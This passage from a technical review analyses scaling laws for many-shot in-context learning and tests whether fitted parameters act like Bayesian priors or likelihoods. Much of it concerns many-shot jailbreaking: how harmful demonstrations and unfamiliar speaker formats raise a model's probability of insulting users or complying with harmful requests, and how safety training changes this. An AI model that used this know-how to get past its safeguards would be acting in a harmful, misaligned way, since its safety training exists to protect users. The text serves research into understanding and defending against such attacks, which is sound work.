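- **The truth has to come from the learner's own prior.** The curves average over all possible truths in proportion to their prior probability. Experimenters deliberately choose personas that a chatbot is unlikely to adopt, so such an average says little about them.
- **There have to be enough examples.** The result for K numbers holds only when n is much larger than a measure of how flexible the set of candidates is, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. Bialek and colleagues expect that for many real tasks this stage is out of reach.
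- **The prior has to favour some functions over others.** *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, which sets out the same theory, notes that a learner with infinitely many unknown numbers and no such preference learns nothing.

Language probably meets them better than most data. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* cites Claude Shannon's experiment on how well people can guess the next letter of English, and later analyses of large collections of text, which found power-law growth. A good predictor of text should therefore show a power law in the number of tokens it has read, as language models do. But the yes/no answers of one consistent character are much simpler than English text. To account for these answers, a Bayesian explanation has to say why almost nothing in the model's prior comes close to the character. So far, such an explanation can accommodate exponents below 1 but doesn't predict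 them.

### Averages over many prompts

A power law can also appear in the average when no single prompt follows one. Suppose the excess NLL of each prompt falls exponentially, as C·e^(−rn), and that the speed r differs between prompts. If the speeds follow a gamma distribution (a common family of distributions for positive quantities) with shape α and rate n_c, the average over all prompts is

C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α)

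This is the bounded power law of Anil and colleagues without its floor. Their exponent would then describe the spread of speeds, not how a model learns from any one prompt.

If the bounded curve from the earlier table, with C = 4, n_c = 8 and α = 0.5, came from averaging, a tenth of the prompts would halve their NLL every four shots or faster, while almost a third would need 69 shots or more for each halving. At 128 shots, the slowest 28% of prompts would account for about 85% of the average NLL, so the right-hand end of the curve would mostly reflect that minority.

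The speed has to stay the same within a prompt and differ between prompts. Random draws of questionnaire items don't guarantee this. If each item has its own Bayes factor and the experimenter draws the items independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so the mean curve still falls exponentially once the target dominates. Lasting differences in speed need another cause. For example, a model might give more weight to demonstrations that resemble the final question, which would keep the shift slow for some questions however many shots there are. Pooling several personas or data sets in one average would also produce lasting differences.

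Researchers have already found this effect in repeated sampling, where a model tries the same problem k times and succeeds if any attempt is correct. Brown and colleagues (2024) found that the negative log of the average success rate falls as a power law in k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this should be surprising. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the negative log success rate for that problem falls exponentially with k.

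Schaeffer and colleagues checked this problem by problem, using Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and several commercial and open models on 159 prompts from a safety benchmark. The curve for every individual problem fell exponentially, while nearly all of the averages across problems followed power laws. They then proved that, for large k, the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of success rates across problems behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, and, under mild conditions, only if it does. The average falls more slowly than the individual curves because a few very hard problems stay unsolved for a long time.

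For example, success rates spread evenly between zero and some maximum give an exponent of 1, and a beta distribution gives an exponent equal to its first parameter. If no success rate falls below some positive minimum, there is no power law. This explains the one exception in the data, Llama 3 8B, whose average fell faster than any power law. Every prompt had at least one success within the sampling budget, so the model had no long tail of near-zero rates.

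The gamma calculation is closely related, because a gamma distribution with shape α has this kind of density near zero. But the argument only partly carries over to shots. Attempts in repeated sampling are independent by design, so the exponential for each problem follows from arithmetic. A model reads its shots together, so whether the curve for each prompt falls exponentially has to be measured.

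Plotting single prompts would test whether the power law comes from averaging across prompts. An experimenter would fix one final question, add demonstrations one at a time from a fixed list, and record the NLL after each. On a plot of the log of the NLL above its floor against n, prompts with exponential decay would give straight lines with different slopes once the persona dominates, while prompts that each follow a power law would give curves that flatten. Straight lines would support the view that the model chooses among fixed personas and that the power law is a product of averaging. Flattening curves would rule this out, leaving richer hypothesis spaces, a discount on evidence, or simple averaging in attention heads as possible explanations.

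The existing experiments were not designed to study single curves. Bigelow and colleagues drew a random final question for each sequence of demonstrations and reported averages. Arora and colleagues recorded a probability at every shot of a growing prompt, but each probability is for a different question, which would make single curves jagged.

### What a discount on evidence means

In the belief dynamics model of Bigelow and colleagues, the log odds grow as n^(1−α), where n is the number of shots. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, 128 shots add about as much to the log odds as 11 shots would without the discount (α = 0). Whether a Bayesian reasoner can discount examples this way depends on what it assumes about them.

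A Bayesian should discount examples that it regards as correlated, just as a hundred newspapers reprinting one agency report should count as one source. Persona answers can be correlated in a similar way when the alternative to the target is a mixture of possible speakers. Suppose the target always gives the matching answer, while the alternative is a speaker whose rate of matching is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The alternative then produces n matches in a row with probability 1/(n+1), so the log Bayes factor is ln(n+1). The first answer doubles the odds for the target, the second multiplies them by 1.5, and the hundredth by only 1.01, because a speaker who has matched 99 times will probably match again whether or not it is the target.

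This discount is large and needs no extra parameter. With a prior of 0.01, the target overtakes the crowd after 98 shots, compared with 3.3 in the example with a single alternative. Even 128 shots provide less than 5 units of evidence.

For the evidence to grow as √n, as in the belief dynamics model with α = 0.5, the crowd must contain few speakers who nearly match the target. Suppose the density of speakers who miss a fraction x of the answers falls like e^(−B/x) as x approaches 0. The probability of n matches in a row is then roughly e^(−2√(Bn)), so the log Bayes factor is about 2√(Bn), and γ = 1 corresponds to B = 0.25. In such a crowd, speakers who miss one answer in ten are uncommon, and speakers who miss one in a hundred are practically absent. This seems a reasonable description of ordinary characters answering a psychopathy questionnaire, so the formula can be read as exact Bayesian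 updating against a suitable crowd.

Bigelow and colleagues instead justify the discount empirically. With their likelihoods, Bayes' rule gives each answer its full weight, but measured curves rise more slowly than this predicts. They therefore multiply the total by n^(−α), a correction that doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

The patch has odd consequences when the answers are mixed. In the general expression, the log Bayes factor is γ·n^(−α) times the number of matching answers minus the number of contrary ones. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, 16 matching answers give a log Bayes factor of 4. Adding eight more matching and eight contrary answers keeps the difference at 16 but raises n to 32, so the log Bayes factor drops to 2.8. For a Bayesian with these likelihoods, the added answers would cancel exactly. The formula depends on the total number of answers, so each new answer also reduces the weight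 of the earlier ones. This effect can't be detected with prompts in which every answer matches.

#### The argument from limited resources

Wurgaft and colleagues, from whom Bigelow and colleagues took the discount, do offer a reason for it, but their reason concerns training. They take up *rational analysis*, an approach from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best possible given the learner's limits. In their account, training is a choice between two strategies, the memorizing and the generalizing predictor, and each training sequence is evidence for one or the other. They assume two limits:

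1. A network's loss falls as a power law in the amount of training data, so it takes less from each new sequence than an ideal learner would.
2. Networks prefer simple strategies. The prior of a strategy falls with its complexity, which the researchers estimate by compressing its code and data.

After N training steps, the log odds of the memorizing strategy are

η = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔK^β

ΔL is the generalizing predictor's average loss minus the memorizing predictor's, and ΔK^β is the penalty for the extra complexity of memorizing, where β is fitted. The complexity term acts as a prior that favours generalizing, and the evidence term eventually outweighs it. Solving η = 0 for N gives a crossover formula of the same form as the one Bigelow and colleagues use for shots.

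With three parameters fitted to 11 training runs, the formula predicted the networks' outputs closely, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. It also correctly predicted that the switch to memorizing comes disproportionately later as the number of training tasks grows. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed either assumption, the predictions got worse. They conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian under these assumptions, and argue that the useful question is under which assumptions it is Bayesian. They also report a deviation that their assumptions don't cover, which depends on how the training step size changes over time.

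This supports a discount in training, where the network has to change its weights step by step. The weights stay fixed while a model reads a prompt, so a discount on shots would have to come from some other limit, such as how much information about earlier answers a layer can pass on. Bigelow and colleagues rely on the measured power laws and don't identify such a limit.

The urn experiments even suggest that small transformers don't need one. Both predictors weigh every ball in the prompt in full, and a weighted average of the two still predicts the networks' outputs in sequences of 128 or 256 balls. However, those networks had trained only on such sequences. A hundred questionnaire items in a row are much less familiar to a chatbot, which could well use the evidence less efficiently.

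#### From a power law to a stretched exponential

The discount is also inconsistent, because the formula doesn't reproduce the power law used to derive it. Its NLL ends up as about e^(−b − γ·n^(1−α)), a *stretched exponential*, which falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential but eventually faster than any power law.

With A = 0.5 and α = 0.5 in the starting assumption, the NLL is 0.044 above its floor at 128 shots. These values give γ = 1. With b = −4, the formula gives 0.0007 at 128 shots, which is about 66 times smaller. The formula's log-log slope at that point is −5.7, while the assumed slope is −0.5.

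The cause is how Bigelow and colleagues define the discount. They divide the model's total NLL under the power law by the total NLL of an optimal Bayesian, which they take to be n. But n is the penalty that the alternative persona accumulates. An optimal Bayesian soon stops believing in the alternative, and by the limit derived above, the Bayesian's total NLL would never exceed about 4 when b = −4. The n^(1−α) term is therefore best treated as a flexible curve that fits the data, not as a consequence of the power law.

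### How fast the log odds grow

For the NLL to fall to zero as a power law, the log odds of a matching answer must grow as the logarithm of n. If the odds are (n/n_c)^α, the log odds are α·ln(n/n_c), and the NLL is about (n_c/n)^α when n is large. The learner with an unknown rate is an example, with log odds of ln(n+1). With two fixed personas, the log odds instead grow linearly with n, at least until the curve nears the ceiling P+, and in the belief dynamics model they grow as n^(1−α).

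The table compares the three curves, with numbers chosen so that they all cross a probability of 0.5 at 16 shots with the same steepness. Each cell gives the probability of a matching answer and, in brackets, the NLL.

| Shots | Log odds grow as n: −2 + n/8 | Log odds grow as √n: −4 + √n | Log odds grow as log n: 2·ln(n/16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 (1.7) | 0.12 (2.1) | 0.06 (2.8) |
| 16 | 0.50 (0.69) | 0.50 (0.69) | 0.50 (0.69) |
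| 32 | 0.88 (0.13) | 0.84 (0.17) | 0.80 (0.22) |
| 64 | 0.998 (0.0025) | 0.98 (0.018) | 0.94 (0.061) |
| 128 | 0.999999 (0.0000008) | 0.9993 (0.0007) | 0.985 (0.016) |

The probabilities in any row differ by at most 0.12, and fitting each formula to the same data would narrow the gaps. All three formulas will therefore look good if an experimenter fits probabilities. The NLLs at 128 shots differ by a factor of about 19,000, so the formulas are easier to tell apart by comparing NLLs on a logarithmic scale late in the curve.

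Arora and colleagues measured their errors on raw probabilities, so the late part of each curve hardly affected the scores. Besides the two power laws, they compared their Bayesian law with a *logistic* formula, C/(1 + (n/n_c)^(−α)) + K, in which the probability rises from a floor K to a ceiling C + K. Between these limits it behaves like log odds that grow as the logarithm of n. On their seven Gemma and Llama models, it had the lowest average NRMSE:

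| Formula | Average NRMSE, seven models | Error when forecasting synthetic curves from their first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.1599 | 0.0814 |
| Bayesian | 0.1628 | 0.0493 |
| Bounded power law | 0.1637 | 0.1138 |
| Power law | 0.1675 | 0.0621 |

The logistic formula beat the Bayesian law on all seven models. The margins were small, but this was the only statistically significant result among the Bayesian law's three comparisons. The Bayesian law has a lower average than the bounded power law only because of Gemma 7B, and it did slightly worse on the other six models.

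The order changes in the last column, where the Bayesian law made the best forecasts. Those curves came from small networks trained on five hidden Markov models. With a small, fixed set of sources like this, Bayes' rule does predict an exponential approach to the ceiling. Nobody knows how many sources a commercial model distinguishes. If it treats characters as a continuum, Bayes' rule predicts something closer to log odds that grow as log n.

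## Which fitted parameters behave like priors and which like likelihoods

Researchers have drawn conclusions about language models from the names they give to the parameters fitted to many-shot curves. Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning lowers a model's prior for harmful behaviour but doesn't change its knowledge of that behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues conclude that activation steering changes the prior. Whether a parameter should be called a prior depends on how it changes when the model or the prompt changes.

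### The parallel-curves test

Under Bayes' rule, an intervention that divides the prior odds by ten and changes nothing else also divides the posterior odds by ten at every n. The curve of log posterior odds against n therefore shifts down by ln 10, or about 2.3, and stays parallel to the original. This holds whether the evidence grows in proportion to n, √n or ln n, so testing for a parallel shift doesn't require assuming a formula for that growth.

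An intervention on the likelihoods changes what each demonstration contributes but not the zero-shot log odds, and the gap between the curves grows with n. The table shows both cases for a model whose log odds follow −4 + √n, with the probability of the persona in brackets.

| Shots | Before | Lower prior: −6 + √n | Weaker evidence: −4 + ½·√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 (0.02) | −6 (0.002) | −4 (0.02) |
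| 4 | −2 (0.12) | −4 (0.02) | −3 (0.05) |
| 16 | 0 (0.50) | −2 (0.12) | −2 (0.12) |
| 36 | 2 (0.88) | 0 (0.50) | −1 (0.27) |
| 64 | 4 (0.98) | 2 (0.88) | 0 (0.50) |

At 16 shots the two interventions give the same probability, so an experiment at a single prompt length can't tell them apart. Measuring the probability at zero shots and at the highest shot counts can distinguish them.

The test applies to the persona's posterior, not to the probability of its answer. In the earlier Bayesian scaling law example (P+ = 0.9, P− = 0.05, κ = 0.1), lowering the prior from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the persona's log odds by 2.3 at every n. The log odds of the matching answer fall by 0.15 at zero shots, 1.8 at 16 and 0.08 at 40. The two answer curves separate and then meet again because they have the same floor and ceiling.

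The test also assumes that only the target's prior changes. Training that makes a psychopath less likely probably makes dozens of similar characters less likely too. This changes the mix of characters that the target is compared against, which changes the Bayes factor of each answer. Even a model that updates exactly by Bayes' rule would then fail the test. A failure therefore rules out the claim that training rescaled only the odds of one persona, but not Bayesian updating.

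A likelihood parameter should respond to how informative each example is. The efficiency coefficient κ did so in the synthetic experiments, rising with the length of the examples. Nobody has varied the informativeness of persona demonstrations to check whether α or γ responds too. The papers discussed here also don't plot the gap in log odds before and after an intervention, so we have to apply the test using the fitted parameters.

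### What the intercept absorbs

On a yes/no questionnaire, where F is close to zero, the NLL late in the curve nearly equals the odds against the matching answer. If the prior odds fall by a factor of ten, the odds against rise tenfold at every n, and C·n^(−α) becomes 10·C·n^(−α). The intercept C increases tenfold while the exponent α stays the same, as we would expect if C measured the prior.

However, C also absorbs some changes in the evidence. Suppose the model makes use of only every second shot. Then n/2 takes the place of n, and the NLL becomes

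C·(n/2)^(−α) = 2^α · C·n^(−α)

If a model ignores half its shots and α = 0.5, C rises by 41% and α stays the same. The exponent changes only if every shot adds proportionally less to the log odds. For a power law the log odds grow as α·ln(n/n_c), so halving them halves α. In the law of Arora and colleagues, evidence is proportional to n, so ignoring half the shots has the same effect as giving each shot half its weight, and κ covers both. In a power law the two affect different parameters. A constant α with a higher C could therefore mean a lower prior or a model that uses fewer of its shots.

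### Training that raised C

Anil and colleagues fitted the power law to snapshots of a model at several stages of its ordinary chatbot training. This training included supervised learning, which teaches the model to reproduce good answers, and reinforcement learning, which teaches it to produce answers that score well. C rose during both, while α did not fall and F did not shift significantly. The behaviour started out less likely, but more demonstrations still made it more likely at the same rate.

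They then trained directly on many-shot prompts with one to ten demonstrations, some harmful and some harmless, and a final answer that was always harmless. On test prompts with up to 30 harmful demonstrations, C had risen again and α had hardly changed. Reinforcement learning with such prompts on a smaller model in the Claude 2.0 family gave the same result. Varying the share of these prompts in the training mix, up to a half, made no qualitative difference.

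These results are the main evidence that training changes only the prior. They are weaker evidence than they appear, because they were measured on free replies, where the NLL reflects how unlikely both the wording and the behaviour are.

For insults, the wording accounts for far more of the NLL than whether the model insults the user at all. After eight shots, the finished Claude 2.0 insulted the user in about half of its replies, so the behaviour contributed about ln 2, or 0.7, to an NLL of more than 100. A lower prior can't have raised the NLL at that point by more than 0.7. But Anil and colleagues call the rise in the intercept during reinforcement learning "dramatic", and they plot it on an axis that runs from about 100 to 160. Most of the rise probably reflects wording, which is part of a persona's likelihood. Even when the trained model insults someone, it has become less likely to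 use the data set's words.

The curves don't pass the parallel-curves test exactly either. When the NLL is around 100, the reply's log odds are almost exactly −NLL, so the log odds of two power laws with the same α and F differ by (C₂ − C₁)·n^(−α), which shrinks as n grows. With α = 0.1, a gap of 20 at one shot falls to 14 at 32 shots. The two lines still look almost parallel on a log-log plot.

Reinforcement learning can also change a model's effective temperature, which sets how sharply it prefers its most likely tokens. For a yes/no answer, raising the temperature by a factor T divides the log odds by T at every n. This would shrink the contributions of the prior and the evidence by the same factor, unlike either intervention in the table above. To test this explanation, Anil and colleagues measured the insults curve at six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. The best of them, 1.3, lowered the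 intercept by much less than training had raised it, so temperature explains at most a small part of the increase.

Training on many-shot prompts raises a further difficulty for the Bayesian reading. The final answer in that training data was harmless whatever the demonstrations showed, so an ideal learner would give such demonstrations less weight as evidence about the next answer. This should have changed the likelihood, and α with it, but C changed instead.

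The slope did fall to zero with harmless demonstrations, which is easier to explain. The model had already learned to give harmless answers in the style of the data, so the NLL had little room to fall. The log odds may have kept rising, since a probability close to its ceiling barely changes as evidence accumulates.

### Training that changed the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery found the opposite. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, a mix of many-shot prompts that end in an appropriate answer, ordinary conversations and number puzzles. Afterwards the curves were flatter on all four data sets, one of insults and three of harmful requests. On insults, the slope of log NLL against log shots went from −0.013 to 0.001.

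Half of the many-shot training examples marked the two speakers with the model's standard labels, and half used other labels. The slopes and intercepts for the other labels allow the clearest comparison, because the results table gives them in full both before and after training.

| Data set | Slope before | Slope after | Intercept before | Intercept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | −0.022 | −0.013 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
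| Harmful requests, set 2 | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The intercept on insults is the same before and after training, but the slope changes sign. If training had moved only the prior, the intercept should have changed most. The positive slopes are a stronger objection to that explanation, because they mean that more demonstrations made the demonstrated behaviour slightly less likely, which no change of prior can produce. A Bayesian would behave this way only if each demonstration had become weak evidence against the behaviour. It would be sensible to learn this from training prompts in which a long run of bad answers always ends with a good one.

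These straight-line fits don't separate out the floor, so the flatter slope alone could mean that the floor rose and the rest of the NLL shrank. A higher floor can't turn a falling curve into a rising one, but on set 1 the slope stayed negative, so we can't exclude this explanation there.

Counts of sampled replies are consistent with training having changed how the model uses evidence, although they can't prove it. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, rated 97% of the untrained model's replies inappropriate after 48 shots of insults, compared with 3% of the trained model's, a drop of about 7 in log odds. If training had lowered the whole curve by 7, the share at zero shots would have fallen from 2% to about 0.002%, but the judge rated 3% inappropriate after training. With 100 replies per condition, though, a few mistakes by the judge could account for all of these zero-shot cases.

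The training did not weaken in-context learning in general. The model scored essentially the same as before on a task where it must infer from examples alone whether strings of ones and zeros count as even or odd. The weight of demonstrations can therefore fall for one kind of behaviour without changing for others. Anil and colleagues had warned that this might be hard if both kinds relied on the same circuits.

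Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the disagreement about slopes to their use of several kinds of speaker label in training. They report that without this variety the model did not generalise beyond its training set. The length of the training prompts may matter as much. They trained on prompts with 8 to 65 shots of insults and 8 to 49 of harmful requests, then tested on 0 to 48 shots, almost entirely within the training range. The earlier team trained on at most ten shots and tested on up to 30. A model could learn to disregard demonstrations in prompts of the lengths it was trained on but still use them in longer ones. Neither experiment tests this, because the later one had no room for longer prompts and the earlier one did not train on long prompts. The experiments also used different models, the later one from 2024 and the earlier one from 2023, and I know of no repeat of the comparison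 on a larger or newer model.

Training can therefore change the part of the curve that corresponds to evidence. The claim that it changes only the prior holds at best for particular training recipes.

### Why would format change only C?

Anil and colleagues also changed how the prompt marks the two speakers. On the insults data, these changes moved C substantially and left α almost the same. This is odd on a Bayesian view, because the format is part of the demonstrations. If it altered how strongly each demonstration points to a persona, the slope α should have changed.

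One explanation is that format affects the prior. The researchers suggest that the altered prompts lie outside the data used in safety training, which may weaken the model's trained default in those prompts. The persona would then start with higher prior odds against that default, and each demonstration would count for as much as before. On this account, the prior depends on the kind of conversation the model infers from the prompt.

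Rescaling n would have the same effect. If an unfamiliar format led the model to use only some of its shots, or to use them more fully, C would be multiplied by s^(−α), where s is the effective number of shots per actual shot. We can't distinguish this from a change in the prior using the power law alone.

A third possibility is that the model needs a few shots to learn the format. To test this, Anil and colleagues took the average difference between the activations at the user's label and at the assistant's label over 1,000 conversations, and measured how closely the activations at new, unrelated labels aligned with it. The alignment improved over the first few exchanges of a conversation, but hardly changed for the standard labels. So the model does infer who is speaking from the prompt. But an initial delay of this kind can't explain a lasting shift in C. If the model used the first three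 shots only to learn the labels, the NLL would be C·(n − 3)^(−α). With α = 0.5, that is twice the original NLL at 4 shots but only 5% above it at 32, so the curves would converge.

Ackerman and Panickssery found that other speaker labels flattened the slope on the three sets of harmful requests. On insults the slope was −0.013 with either kind of label. The earlier experiment also used insults, so the two papers agree where they overlap. The wider claim that format never affects the slope is based on that single data set. Ackerman and Panickssery think their small model partly failed to parse the new labels. If so, the demonstrations would have given it less evidence, and the slope should flatten.

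### Fine-tuning with known sources

Arora and colleagues also fine-tuned the small networks they had trained on five HMMs. Each network received new documents only from HMM 0, in amounts from 1% to 100% of five passes through the original data. An ideal Bayesian would raise its prior for HMM 0 and keep its knowledge of how the other four behave, since the new documents contain no information about them.

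The fitted prior did move to HMM 0, but abruptly, once the amount of fine-tuning passed a threshold that was higher for larger networks. This jump could have come from a gradual change inside the network. If the log prior odds rise steadily, the prior itself follows an S-curve, and the amounts of fine-tuning were spaced roughly logarithmically, which makes the rise look even sharper.

Fine-tuning also changed the fitted probability of each HMM's own examples, lowering it for the four sources left out of the fine-tuning. This matters more than a change in the prior, because the fitted probability is an upper limit that no number of demonstrations can raise. After enough fine-tuning, the network had therefore lost some of what it had learned about these sources, and a long prompt could not fully restore it.

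According to the paper's text, the per-example probabilities changed at about the same amount of fine-tuning in networks of every size, while the prior changed much more slowly in larger ones. But according to a figure caption, these probabilities were also suppressed more slowly in larger networks. If the text is right, larger networks began to lose knowledge of the other sources while their prior was still changing, which is the reverse of what a Bayesian would do. According to the introduction, small amounts of training change the prior strongly and leave knowledge of each task intact. That may be true for the smallest amounts, but it isn't true for the whole range.

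For the 16-layer network, the Bayesian law's NRMSE rose from 0.029 with the least fine-tuning to 0.113 with the most, and the three other formulas did no better in practice. Parameters fitted later in fine-tuning are therefore less certain than those from the original networks.

#### Preference optimisation

In a separate experiment, the researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the network on pairs of texts to increase the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. In each pair, the preferred text came from HMM 0 and the rejected text from another HMM.

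A Bayesian model could satisfy the DPO objective by changing only its prior. Moving the prior for HMM 0 from 0.2 towards 1 would make the preferred texts up to five times likelier and the rejected ones almost impossible. In the networks, however, the fitted per-example probabilities fell for both the rejected HMMs and HMM 0. Arora and colleagues point to a known weakness of DPO, that its loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected texts. If the preferred text becomes half as likely and the rejected text a hundredth as likely, the ratio improves by a factor of 50, so the loss falls even though the network has become worse at predicting both.

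All four formulas also fitted the curves less well as DPO went on. In a variant of the experiment where the smaller networks had trained too little beforehand, the favoured source collapsed completely and none of the formulas could describe the results. Here the intervention clearly changed the likelihoods, and both the ceiling and the shape of the curve changed too.

### Llama 3.1 8B, Base and Instruct

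Arora and colleagues fitted the Bayesian law to two versions of a real model, Llama 3.1 8B Base and the Instruct version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They tested both on the three persona questionnaires, a set of harmful requests and two ordinary tasks. Instruct had lower priors for the unsafe behaviours, but with enough shots the fitted posterior approached certainty in both versions. They conclude that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge", perhaps because it uses far less computation than the original training.

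The paper's appendix lists two of the other fitted parameters, both of which differ between the versions. The table below gives two values of P+ for each persona questionnaire, one for answers that fit the trait and one for answers that don't.

| Data set | κ, Base | κ, Instruct | P+, Base | P+, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.62, 0.61 | 1.00, 0.99 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.62, 0.53 | 1.00, 0.98 |
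| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61, 0.63 | 1.00, 0.99 |
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| CREAK (true or false claims) | 0.399 | 0.222 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 0.033 | 1.539 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

If instruction tuning had changed only the priors, the two columns for each parameter would match. On harmful requests P+ fell by more than half, so adding examples raises the probability of complying only to a much lower ceiling in Instruct. Harmful requests are the one case in the table where safety training might have been expected to change the model's knowledge. The fit is poor there, with an NRMSE of 0.19 for Instruct compared with about 0.02 on the personas, so the exact ceiling is doubtful.

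On the questionnaires the change goes the other way. Base levels off at a probability of about 0.6 for the matching answer, where guessing would give 0.5. A fitted posterior close to certainty therefore describes a model that still answers in character only about six times in ten. The more likely explanation is that Base never fully picked up the task, though it may instead have a vague idea of a narcissist. The researchers note that Base "suffers from degradation" on these prompts. If the whole rise is from about 0.5 to 0.6, the fit has little information for locating the prior, so the comparison of priors between the versions is also weak.

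Judging by κ, Base appears to learn two to four times as efficiently as Instruct on the personas, but κ can't be interpreted without the factor ln(P+/P−) that it multiplies, and the appendix doesn't list P−. On Machiavellianism, for example, if P− were 0.1 in Base and 0.01 in Instruct, κ ln(P+/P−) would be about 0.3 per shot in both, so the difference in κ would not mean that Base learns faster. With other values of P−, a difference would remain. The LogiQA figures are even less informative. Base scores 0.23 on four-option questions, which is no better than guessing, so there was hardly any rise for its κ to measure.

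By the relation F = −ln P+, the two versions would have floors of about 0.48 and almost zero for Machiavellianism. Anil and colleagues saw no significant shift in the floor during training, but their snapshots came from partway through chatbot training, and the largest change may happen at its start.

### Steering as a shift of b

The belief dynamics model assumes that a change in steering strength shifts the whole curve by the same amount in log odds, so fitting the model also tests whether the curves are parallel. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a single γ to all 29 strengths of each persona. If steering had changed the weight of the evidence instead, a single γ would have fitted poorly and the predictions for held-out strengths would have been less accurate. Those predictions were accurate, so the curves must be at least roughly parallel over the range where the probability changes visibly.

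That range is narrow. Log odds of 5 and 7 correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.999, and we couldn't tell from a plot of probabilities or a correlation whether a gap of 2 had grown or shrunk there. The team also did not fit a rival formula in which γ depends on steering strength, so we don't know whether it would do worse, or by how much. The S-shaped response to steering does favour a shift in the prior, because it appeared across prompt lengths and faded only when the probability neared its ceiling. A change in γ would have no effect without demonstrations and little effect with very few.

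At large steering strengths, where the shift breaks down, the probability of a matching answer returns to 0.5 even when the prompt contains many demonstrations. A large change in the prior should instead drive the probability to 0 or 1. The return to chance suggests that the model has stopped using the question, the demonstrations or both, which is a failure of the likelihoods.

Two smaller findings suggest that b and γ are not as separate as the formula makes them. Bigelow and colleagues attribute the slow response of narcissism to a weak signal, which is a weakness in its likelihood, yet their theory assigns steering to the prior, where the likelihood should play no part. Also, when plotted against n^(1−α), some of the traits with a higher prior, such as an interest in science, rose more sharply or levelled off earlier than the low-prior personas. A higher b alone would only start the same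 curve further along. The model allows different traits to have different values of γ, so this doesn't contradict it, but it does mean that these traits differ in more than their priors.

Without steering or demonstrations, Bigelow and colleagues' formula reduces to log odds = b, so anyone can check b against the measured zero-shot probability. The floor P− prevents the same check on the prior ρ in the Bayesian scaling law. Bigelow and colleagues had zero-shot measurements but included them in the fit, and they don't report how closely b matches them.

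### The parameters side by side

In the table, "prior" means a parameter should shift the log-odds curve by a constant, and "likelihood" means it should vary with the information in each demonstration.

| Parameter | Proposed role | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Prior | Rose during ordinary and targeted training while α held still; a lower prior would have this effect late in a yes/no curve | Also rises if the model uses fewer of its shots; on free replies it mostly measures wording; stayed at 0.37 on insults when Ackerman and Panickssery trained the behaviour away |
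| α | Likelihood (speed of learning) | Larger in larger models; fell with training that taught a model to disregard demonstrations | Did not change when Anil and colleagues trained on many-shot prompts with harmless endings |
| F | Likelihood (how predictable the persona's answers are) | High for free replies, near zero for one-word answers; steady during training | Its Bayesian counterpart, P+, differs greatly between Base and Instruct |
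| ρ | Prior | Close to the true value in synthetic data; moved to the source used in fine-tuning | Moved together with P+; poorly determined for Base, whose answers barely rise above chance |
| P+ | Likelihood (ceiling) | Visible where the curve levels off; fell for sources left out of fine-tuning | DPO lowered it for the favoured source too; in Base it may measure failure to grasp the task |
| P− | Likelihood (floor) | Sets the zero-shot probability when the prior is small | Only a fit can separate it from the prior; no listed values for Base and Instruct |
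| κ | Likelihood (evidence per shot) | Rose with the length of synthetic examples | Not part of Bayes' rule; can't be compared between models without P+ and P− |
| b | Prior (log odds) | One γ and one α served for 29 steering strengths | The formula makes the curves parallel by design; strong steering leads to chance and not to certainty |
| γ | Likelihood (strength of evidence) | Needed no adjustment for steering at small strengths | Nobody has varied how informative the demonstrations are; can trade off against b and α in a fit |

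## Tests of Bayesian updating that do not rest on the shape of the curve

Every answer in a standard many-shot prompt fits the persona, so any learner that gives some weight to its examples will produce a rising curve. The curve therefore can't distinguish Bayes' rule from much cruder rules. For example, a *recency learner* might start with a probability of 0.01 for the matching answer. After each example, it moves a tenth of the way towards 1 if the answer matched and towards 0 if it didn't. After n matching answers its probability is 1 − 0.99·0.9ⁿ, which is 0.53 at seven shots and 0.88 at twenty.

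The recency learner's crudeness shows only when the answers disagree. Its probability is 0.23 after ten matching answers followed by ten contrary ones, and 0.65 if the contrary answers come first. A Bayesian who treats the answers as independent draws from one speaker gives the same probability in either order. Bigelow and colleagues include contrary answers in their likelihood but never tested that part of it.

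A Bayesian learner has to meet four further conditions, whatever its curve looks like:

1. The order of the examples makes no difference to its forecast, provided that they are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information about their source.
2. Its forecasts don't drift on average when it extends the series with its own samples. This is the *martingale property*.
3. Its uncertainty about the source shrinks at the right rate as examples accumulate.
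4. A contrary example moves its forecast by the right amount compared with a matching one.

The main test is whether the model is exchangeable, meaning that it gives a series of answers the same probability in any order. By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, a learner with this property behaves exactly like a Bayesian with some prior, so an experimenter can test a chatbot without knowing its prior. But a speaker can change his mind, and a Bayesian who allows for that will rightly give recent answers more weight. A failed test therefore counts against Bayesian updating only if the model had reason to think that order didn't matter.

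### The martingale property

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used the martingale property as a test for language models. Suppose, for example, that a learner predicting coin flips considers every bias equally likely at first and then sees two heads and one tail. It then forecasts heads with probability (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. The learner samples the next flip from this forecast and treats it as real.

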